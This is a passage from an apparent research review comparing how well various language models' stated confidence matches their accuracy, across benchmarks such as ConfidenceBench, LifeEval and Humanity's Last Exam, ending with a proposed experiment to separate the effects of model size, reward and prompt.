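| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, just ahead of the volunteer. With only 200 questions, each score could have a standard error of up to about 0.02, so the ranking of the top few might well change with different questions.

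Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. That baseline is hard to beat, because someone who guesses at random is predictably wrong and can get a good Brier score by stating low confidence. The last column gives a fairer comparison, with the score each model would have got by always stating its overall accuracy. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than that, so their confidence was of some use. Gemini 2.5 Pro only matched it, Sonnet 4 did slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little to do with whether it was right.

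The two leaders also differ in this column. Gemini 3.1 Pro could have scored 0.143 by stating 83% throughout, so varying its confidence improved its score by 0.040. The improvement was 0.079 for Opus 4.6 and 0.103 for the volunteer, who could look things up, which must have made it easier to tell which answers were likely to be right.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the larger model of each generation consistently had the better Brier score. That holds for Claude and Gemini, but two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133), did better than GPT-5 with low reasoning effort (0.141). The Brier score also rewards accuracy. By ECE, the larger model was worse in two of the five Claude and Gemini pairs, with Opus 4.5 behind Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behind Gemini 2.5 Flash.

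They also warn that newer models are not always better calibrated, but their example compares Flash-Lite with larger models from the previous generation. Within the Opus line, each newer model had a better Brier score. From 4.1 to 4.5, most of the gain came from higher accuracy, and ECE got slightly worse. From 4.5 to 4.6, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, which explains less than a fifth of the gain, and ECE fell by half. This is good evidence that a new model can report its confidence much better even when its answers are barely more accurate, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic trained for that.

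### High confidence at every level of accuracy

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, 12 models answered chemistry questions and stated a confidence from 0 to 1 after their reasoning. The accuracies are consistent with a set of 210 questions, so differences of a few points are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.027 |
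| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 80.2% | 0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 87.4% | 0.155 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 99.7% | 0.278 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4% | 92.9% | 0.214 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 60.8% | 0.106 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.9% | 98.9% | 0.360 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 98.4% | 0.365 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.0% | 97.9% | 0.379 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 100.0% | 0.424 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.7% | 100.0% | 0.433 |
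| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.6% | 97.4% | 0.498 |

Average stated confidence was at least 97% for seven of the 12 models, but none of the seven was right more than 72% of the time. The paper calls this pattern a "scaling law of miscalibration". GPT-5.4's average confidence was only 7 percentage points above its accuracy, and GPT-5.2's was slightly below its accuracy, although the paper treats Opus 4.6 as the only exception among the commercial models.

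The more accurate models had lower ECEs. The average was 0.151 for the five models above 70% accuracy and 0.366 for the other seven. About three-quarters of that difference comes from the five models' higher accuracy (74% against 59%). Their stated confidence was only slightly lower (89% against 93%).

Calibration also differed widely between models with similar accuracy. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were both right about 63% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 61% for GPT-5.2 and 99% for Gemini. Four models had accuracies between 71.4% and 72.9%, but their ECEs ranged from 0.080 to 0.278. Capability, at least as this test measures it, therefore leaves much of the variation unexplained. The differences seem to follow the developer more closely, since stated confidence was 98% or more for all four Gemini models.

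### Gemini 3.1 Pro in the two surveys

Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place on ConfidenceBench with a Brier score of 0.103, but scored 0.276 in chemistry, where it gave near-certain confidence but answered 28% of the questions incorrectly. Opus 4.6 scored well on both tests.

One possible explanation is that ConfidenceBench gives a lot of credit for recognizing questions that nobody could answer. Suppose a model states 25% confidence on the 50 unknowable questions and guesses 40% of them correctly. On the other 150, it always states 100% and is right 97% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 83% and its Brier score is 0.088, slightly better than Gemini's, even though it expresses no doubt on any of those 150 questions. If the same model were right on 72% of chemistry questions and stated 100% for all of them, it would score 0.28, very close to Gemini's actual result.

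The ConfidenceBench prompt may also have helped by explaining what 25, 50 and 100 mean, which gives the model a ready-made number for a guess. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore be good at recognizing questions it can't answer but bad at judging its answers to ordinary ones. The results may also differ because the preview version tested on ConfidenceBench behaved differently from the version in the chemistry survey.

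### Size within one family

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* makes it easier to see what size does, because it tested several sizes from each of three model families with one prompt. The Qwen2.5 family has the most sizes:

| Parameters | Accuracy, ARC | ECE, ARC | AUROC, ARC | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | ECE, TruthfulQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
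| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

On ARC, accuracy rose by 58 points from the smallest model to the largest, while average stated confidence, estimated by adding accuracy and ECE, rose by about 11 points, from about 83% to 94%. The largest model looks almost perfectly calibrated on ARC, but its ECE was still 0.129 on TruthfulQA, where it was right less often.

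According to the study, ECE falls in larger models because their accuracy rises towards a stated confidence that is high at every size. This doesn't explain why AUROC also rises. The smallest Qwen model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the largest model's was somewhat better. But more capable models weren't always much better at this. In the Llama family, AUROC on ARC rose only from 0.531 to 0.538 between the models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Gemma3-12B answered 89% of ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, barely above chance.

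A flawed test can also distort such comparisons. In the version of TruthfulQA that the study started from, the right option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that tended to choose the first option would have looked both accurate and well calibrated. Shuffling the options lowered the score for always choosing the first one from 100% to 24.8%.

*The Illusion of Certainty* compares Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all trained the same way. Each model was trained to match the token probabilities it produced when shown a worked solution. Average stated confidence was close to 100% at every size. When the researchers replaced the confidence in the training text with the model's own success rate, stated confidence rose with accuracy instead. The smallest model then stated about 30% confidence on average but was right about 58% of the time, so it had become badly underconfident.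 The paper presents this low confidence as an honest reflection of the model's limits.

### Hard questions and easy questions

Moore's survey covered 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to give a probability for every option, and the analysis included only questions that all the models answered in a usable form. On average, the models assigned their preferred answer a probability of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 59%. On SciQ and SAT reading questions, where accuracy was high, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

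Question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Moore's team also built a test called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the actual probability from US life tables, so luck doesn't affect the scores.

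For predictions within 1 year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For predictions within 20 years, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the actual probability rose by 82. If the relationship is roughly linear, the models are calibrated when a prediction has about a two-thirds chance of being right, overconfident below that and underconfident above it.

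People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It needs no special explanation, since confidence that only partly follows accuracy will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The effect complicates comparisons between models because the same test is easier for a stronger model. The stronger model can be well calibrated, or even underconfident, on a test where a weaker model is overconfident, even if its confidence responds to difficulty no better.

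### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval than ordinary chat models. The slope in the table measures how fast overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. It would be 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and about 1 for a model that stated the same confidence for every question.

| Model | Type | Score | Average stated confidence | ECE | Slope |
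|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.782 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.189 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
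| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

The average ECE was 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the six chat models. The two groups were almost equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the difference. The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability was also much higher in the reasoning models (0.94 against 0.48). The closest comparison is between DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which share a base model. R1's confidence followed difficulty closely, while V3's barely did.

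But LifeEval is an unusual test because it requires a probability about the world, which a model can calculate if it has memorized enough of a life table. Models that reason at length are well placed to do this. Recognizing that a recalled fact is wrong is a different task, so the result doesn't guarantee that reasoning models can identify which of their ordinary answers are likely to be wrong.

ConfidenceBench tested GPT-5 on ordinary questions at different reasoning settings, with the weights held fixed. The Brier score was 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. Accuracy varied by less than 2 points and ECE by about 0.01, so the improvement from low effort to the other settings probably came mostly from better discrimination. The improvement was also small, and the low-effort scores had a standard deviation of 0.016 across runs.

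However, fine-tuning for reasoning can make models worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions and lead them to state falsehoods confidently, according to ffrench-Constant and colleagues. They are summarizing AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues of whether models decline such questions.

Both findings can be true, because declining to answer and stating low confidence are different behaviors. On ConfidenceBench's unknowable questions, the better models picked an option and stated about 25% confidence. A test of abstention would count that as a failure to decline, even though a reader could see that the model was unsure. The models were underconfident on these questions, since they guessed right far more than 25% of the time.

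A refusal isn't always a sign of doubt. GPT-5 Nano declined or gave an unusable answer in 18.7% of cases on ConfidenceBench, the highest rate of any model. Most of the benchmark's refusals were on questions about words in books, and most of those refusals were about copyright. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, so a model that refused on copyright grounds got the same credit as one that guessed and reported 25% confidence.

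### Confidence measured by repeated sampling

The link between capability and calibration largely disappears when researchers measure a model's confidence by the agreement among its sampled answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, the calibration error of base models that answered directly didn't vary with their accuracy, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

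A weak model can be calibrated on this measure because its guesses tend to scatter. If its 50 answers to a question include 20 different ones, the most common answer has a low share, so the model's confidence is low too. The confidence a model states as a number doesn't automatically fall when its guesses scatter. The half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant had an ECE of 0.497 on ARC when asked to state its confidence. That model had also been through post-training, which may explain part of the difference.

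For the tuned models and the base models that reasoned step by step, the researchers separated overconfident cases from underconfident ones. A model's overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate, because the most it can do is claim certainty every time. Among the overconfident cases, calibration error had little relation to accuracy beyond that limit. Underconfident models became better calibrated only as they approached perfect accuracy, and the researchers doubt that even this pattern is robust.

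The earlier studies that found larger models better calibrated used multiple-choice questions and measured confidence by the probability of the answer's letter. To give a letter a sensible probability, a model has to connect it with the option it stands for, which small models may do poorly. That could explain why size helps on multiple-choice questions and not on open ones, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* doesn't test this explanation.

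### More recent models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models stronger than those in the two large commercial surveys. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* tested one from each company, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, and found a wide gap in calibration. With clean evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Fable 5's confidence varied more. It was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

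Together, the models from all six labs gave 167 wrong answers, 120 with confidence above 80% and only 15 with confidence below 50%. Recent models are therefore still often highly confident when they are wrong, even though at least one is nearly calibrated on average.

Newer models show some sign of progress. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared older and newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models on judging whether texts were faithful to their sources. In all three families, the newer models' verdicts were more consistent with their stated confidence. This makes their stated confidence more coherent, but not necessarily better calibrated, since a model can state high confidence in a verdict, stick to it and still be wrong.

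GPT-5.6 Sol's lower confidences seem to carry some information. When the evidence was buried, it put 118 of 123 answers in the top band and was right on 81% of them, but it was right on only one of the other five. If answers in the same band count as tied, its AUROC is only about 0.57, because 22 of its 26 errors were in the top band along with nearly all its right answers.

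## What comparisons across models can and cannot establish

When a stronger model has a lower calibration error than a weaker one, the cause may be its confidence, its accuracy or the test. The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, shows how difficult it is to tell these causes apart, because it lists both accuracy and calibration error.

### Accuracy and error on Humanity's Last Exam

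The Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors built the test, which they describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and another language model checks the answer against the key. About three-quarters of the questions aren't multiple choice, so guessing rarely works.

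The leaderboard reports a root mean square (RMS) calibration error. The calculation starts from the same gaps as ECE, but averages their squares and takes the square root. If bin *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *N* answers and has a gap of *g*ₖ, then

$$\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, g_k \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, g_k^2} = \text{RMS error}.$$

The inequality holds because the average of a set of numbers is never larger than their root mean square. Mean confidence therefore can't exceed accuracy plus this error, and it equals that sum only if the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same in every bin. Suppose a model states 90% for half its answers and 50% for the other half, and gets half of each group right. Its accuracy is 50% and its RMS error is 28 points, so the upper limit is 78%, but its mean confidence is 70%.

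Mean confidence also has a lower limit when a model is overconfident in every bin. Each gap between confidence and accuracy is between 0 and 1, so it is at least as large as its own square. Mean confidence is therefore at least accuracy plus the square of the error.

The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale's figures from February 2026. Amazon's Nova Pro had an accuracy of 4.4% and a calibration error of 80 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% and 46 points. Opus's accuracy was 30 points higher and its error 34 points lower. If both models had given the same high confidence for every answer, the error would have been exactly 30 points lower. The upper limit on mean confidence, which is accuracy plus error, was similar for the two models, at 84% for Nova Pro and 80% for Opus.

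These figures are consistent with unchanged confidence but don't prove it. The lower limits are 68% for Nova Pro and 56% for Opus 4.6, so Opus may have been much less confident than Nova Pro.

The pattern holds across the whole leaderboard. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, with an update from September 2026, lists 53 entries that have both figures, most of them without a model name. Grouping them by accuracy gives these averages:

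| Accuracy | Entries | Average accuracy | Average error, points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 6.3% | 79.9 | 86.2 |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18.4% | 60.5 | 78.9 |
| Above 30% | 11 | 41.2% | 44.5 | 85.7 |

Between the bottom group and the top one, accuracy rose by 35 points and calibration error fell by 35. The same two figures would result if the models stated about 86% confidence regardless of their accuracy, so the fall in error alone does not show that calibration improved greatly.

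However, two entries with almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, have calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. The first entry's average stated confidence can't have been more than about 67%. The second's must have been at least 72% if it was overconfident throughout, and may have been as high as 97%. A model can therefore have that level of accuracy without the usual degree of overconfidence.

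The leading model has also not always been the better calibrated one. In August 2025, the top entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50 points. A year later, the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39 points. Accuracy more than doubled, but the error fell by only 11 points, much less than it would have if confidence had stayed the same.

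### Questions that earlier models had failed

HLE's method of choosing questions may also have inflated the errors. Contributors tried each question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went forward. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this check.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to its answers on 100 questions and gets 20 of them wrong. On those 20 alone, its confidence is 80% and its accuracy is zero, so its calibration error is 80 points. A later model that makes different mistakes will get some of the 20 right and will have a smaller error on them, even if it is no better at estimating whether its answers are correct.

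The real effect must be smaller than in this example, because the models sometimes give a different answer when asked again, and a model that varies its confidence will be less confident on the questions it gets wrong. But the effect makes the oldest models look worst, so some of the apparent progress in newer models may come from how the questions were selected.

### The same trap in the Brier score

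If Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had given its overall accuracy on ConfidenceBench, 82.7%, as its confidence in every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.143. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with an accuracy of 55.3%, would have scored 0.247 by the same method. The difference of 0.104 comes only from the difference in accuracy.

On a very hard test, this effect reverses. A model with Nova Pro's accuracy on HLE could get a Brier score of 0.042 by always stating 4.4% confidence, while one with Opus 4.6's accuracy would get 0.226 by always stating 34.4%. The weaker model would score far better only because its failures are more predictable.

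### Other differences between the models

Even after correcting for accuracy, we can't attribute the remaining difference in calibration to size or general capability, because a new model usually also differs from the old one in its data and post-training. The HLE results for the named Google and OpenAI models show how much these other differences can matter. The last two columns give the limits on mean confidence, and the lower limit assumes that the model is overconfident in every bin.

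| Model | Accuracy | Error, points | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 82% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 73% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 71% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 82% | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 77% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 50% | 75% |

Google's calibration error fell by 38 points while accuracy rose by 41, so the rise in accuracy could account for the whole drop in error. OpenAI's calibration error fell by 39 points while accuracy rose by only 23, so GPT-5 must have stated lower confidence on average than GPT-4o did. OpenAI changed something that affected stated confidence, but the leaderboard can't show whether it was the size of the model, the training text, the reward or the longer reasoning.

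The difficulty of the test determines whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in ConfidenceBench. In the chemistry survey, its average confidence equaled its accuracy. On HLE, its calibration error was 46 points, almost certainly from overconfidence, since it was right only about a third of the time.

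A prompt can also suit one model better than another. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage in the usual way, Llama 3.1 70B was much better calibrated than Qwen3 30B, with an ECE of 0.414 against 0.676. When they presented the answer as the user's, Qwen became the better calibrated of the two, as its ECE fell to 0.329 and Llama's only to 0.394. A leaderboard that uses one prompt for every model would rank these two differently depending on the prompt.

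Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of HLE's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and HLE's team partly replicated the finding. Suppose that 30% of the keys are wrong and that models never match the wrong ones. A model that is really right 10% of the time will appear to be right 7% of the time, so if it is perfectly calibrated, it will look overconfident by 3 points. A perfectly calibrated model that is really right 80% of the time will look overconfident by 24 points.

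Wrong answer keys therefore penalize stronger models more and can hide real improvement. HLE's organizers removed errors that readers reported, and they now maintain a corrected version, HLE-Rolling, for use once models reach what Scale Labs calls the original's "noise ceiling." Easier tests also have wrong keys. Meyer and colleagues checked some TriviaQA questions by hand and found one where the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but a model's answer of eight was correct.

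Finally, a developer may have trained a model for calibration without saying so. A newer model would then be better calibrated because its reward favored calibration, but in a comparison between generations the improvement would look like a result of greater capability. Since release reports rarely discuss calibration, outsiders have little way to check.

### A case study of six models

In October 2026, Lee published a case study in which stated confidence depended much more on which model gave it than on whether the answer was right. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered an exam question by hand: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Six models had to match each answer to a writer's age and sex and state their confidence in each match. The teenager's answer is formal and cautious, while the oldest writer's is casual and mentions hockey tickets, so judging by style leads to the wrong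 matches.

The table combines four versions of the task, which differ in how the prompt introduces the answers. The last column gives the correlation between a model's stated confidence and whether it was right.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 68% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 88% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 62% | −0.02 |
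| Grok 4.5 | 34% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 85% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 22% | 88% | +0.02 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 both stated an average confidence of 88%, though Gemini was right more than three times as often. We can calculate from Lee's reported averages and standard deviations that the choice of model accounts for about 60% of the variance in stated confidence. Within any one model, whether the answer was right accounts for at most 7% of the variance, and that maximum comes from GPT-4o, which was more confident when it was wrong.

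Lee warns against generalizing from three texts on one topic. The texts run against stereotype, so a model that relies on style will be most confident where it is wrong. Its confidence could still be informative on ordinary questions. Lee also reports that the signed originals have been lost, so nobody can check the answer key. The case study is better evidence that models differ in their usual level of confidence than that their confidence is uninformative in general.

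OpenAI released GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol about two years apart. When the prompt gave no information about where the answers came from, GPT-4o was overconfident by 60 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by only 1. GPT-5.6 Sol also sometimes declined to match the answers, which GPT-4o never did. Lee suggests that OpenAI may have deliberately trained for calibration, and notes that DeepSeek V4, another recent model, was overconfident by 65 points. Newer models therefore probably don't improve automatically. But OpenAI changed many other things between the two models, so the comparison can't confirm that calibration training caused the improvement.

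Lee also added a sentence to the prompt telling the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% and had no detectable effect on the three weakest models. Lee concludes that prompting can activate calibration a model already has but can't create it. However, the sentence gave the models a hint about the task, and the improvement was in accuracy. Without the hint, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated, with average confidence of 62% and accuracy of 63%. If its confidence stayed near 62% when its accuracy rose to 84%, the hint made its calibration worse.

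### Comparing each assistant with its own base model

A better design compares each assistant with the base model it came from, then tests whether the difference depends on size. This removes many of the differences between developers, because both versions of a model share the same pretraining. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report the figures needed for this comparison at two sizes in each of three model families. The table shows how much ECE, measured from the probabilities of the answer letters, rose from the base model to the assistant with its chat template.

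| Model | Rise in ECE | Assistant's error rate | Assistant's ECE as a share of its error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.100 | 30.9% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.052 | 20.7% | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.199 | 27.0% | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.098 | 16.8% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.360 | 41.9% | about 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 25.5% | 96% |

The larger model's rise was about half the smaller model's or less, which seems to support the capability view.

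The last column suggests a simpler reason. Overconfidence can't exceed the error rate, so the larger models, which make fewer errors, have less room for it. (This assumes that the ECEs cover only the chosen answers, as the Gemma figures imply.) Relative to the error rate, overconfidence hardly shrinks with size. It is a little over half the error rate for both Llama assistants and nearly equal to it for both Gemma assistants.

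When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models for their confidence, they asked about all four options in turn. Exactly one option in four is right whatever the model's ability, so a stronger model gets no automatic advantage from its accuracy. The rises in ECE were then:

| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.165 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.086 | 0.240 | 0.177 |
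| Qwen3 4B | 0.051 | 0.200 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.061 | 0.272 | 0.209 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.634 | 0.257 | 0.203 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.275 | 0.156 | 0.120 |

In the Llama and Qwen families, post-training harmed the larger model more with all three ways of asking. The harm shrank with size only in Gemma. So the apparent benefit of size depends on the kind of confidence measured, and it mostly disappears in the measures that higher accuracy alone can't improve.

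This design still leaves several differences uncontrolled. A developer may post-train its small and large models on different data or for different lengths of time, and two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend. The base models also differ in calibration. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.173 with percentages, half that of the 8B version, so its ECE had more room to rise. Its ECE did rise more, but the 70B assistant was still better calibrated than the 8B assistant. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the different stages of post-training.

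### What a shared problem implies

In all 24 comparisons in the two tables, the assistant had a higher ECE than its base model. All 53 entries on the HLE leaderboard have calibration errors of at least 20 points. Results this consistent across developers and model sizes are unlikely to come from one company's mistake, and they support the idea that some shared cause makes models overconfident.

Similar training objectives could make every model overconfident, but so could other things the models share. They learn from overlapping collections of web text, and often from examples written by earlier models. They receive questions in similar chat formats, and researchers test them on the same benchmarks. Comparing the models can't show which factor is responsible, because testing a factor this way requires some models without it.

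In Lee's case study, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4, which come from three different developers, all most often attributed the 17-year-old's answer to the 28-year-old woman. They may have learned the same assumption about how teenagers write because they were trained on similar text. If so, their confident errors have a common cause in the data. Changing the reward might not remove the assumption, although it could teach the models to be less sure of it.

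### An experiment that could separate the causes

To separate the effects of size, reward and prompt, researchers would have to vary all three independently. They could start with base models of four sizes, all trained on the same text. From each, they would train three assistants on identical problems: one by imitating solutions, one with a binary correctness reward, and one with a reward that also scores confidence, such as RLCR. They would then test all 12 assistants with the same three prompts. One prompt might ask for a single number, another for a distribution over possible answers, and the third might present the model's answer as the user's.

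This gives 36 combinations. Training each assistant three times from different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. The researchers should also test the four base models to learn how confident each was before post-training.

Researchers need to match the models' accuracy, or larger models will look better calibrated for the same reason that affects the HLE results. They could sample 100 answers per question from each model and use 50 to estimate its success rate on that question. Then, among questions with similar success rates, they could compare stated confidence with accuracy in the other 50 answers. For example, they could compare how confident a small model and a large one are on the questions that each gets right about 60% of the time. Using separate halves avoids HLE's selection problem, in which a model's bad luck on a question makes the question more likely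 to count as hard.

Suppose the small models state 90% on these questions after training with the binary reward. The three views then predict different changes:

- If the capability view is right, the larger models will state something close to 60%, with the same reward and the plainest prompt.
- If prompting is enough, a prompt chosen on one set of questions will bring the binary-reward models close to 60% on other sets, including easier ones where the right number is higher.
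- If only different training removes the problem, confidence will stay too high at every size and with every prompt, except in the models whose reward scored it.

A better prompt might also work only in the largest models, which would suggest that size gives a model a usable estimate and the prompt gets the model to report it. To detect this, researchers would need to test every prompt at every size and measure AUROC on the same mix of easy and hard questions for each model.

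This experiment would show which changes remove overconfidence, but not where it came from, because all the models would have been trained on the same text. To test the imitation account, researchers would also have to vary the text. For example, they could continue training copies of one base model on documents that differ only in how confident their writers sound, and see whether the copies' stated confidence in the same answers differs. The results would apply most directly to open models small enough to train dozens of times. At present, only the developers of the largest commercial models could test whether the results hold for those models too.
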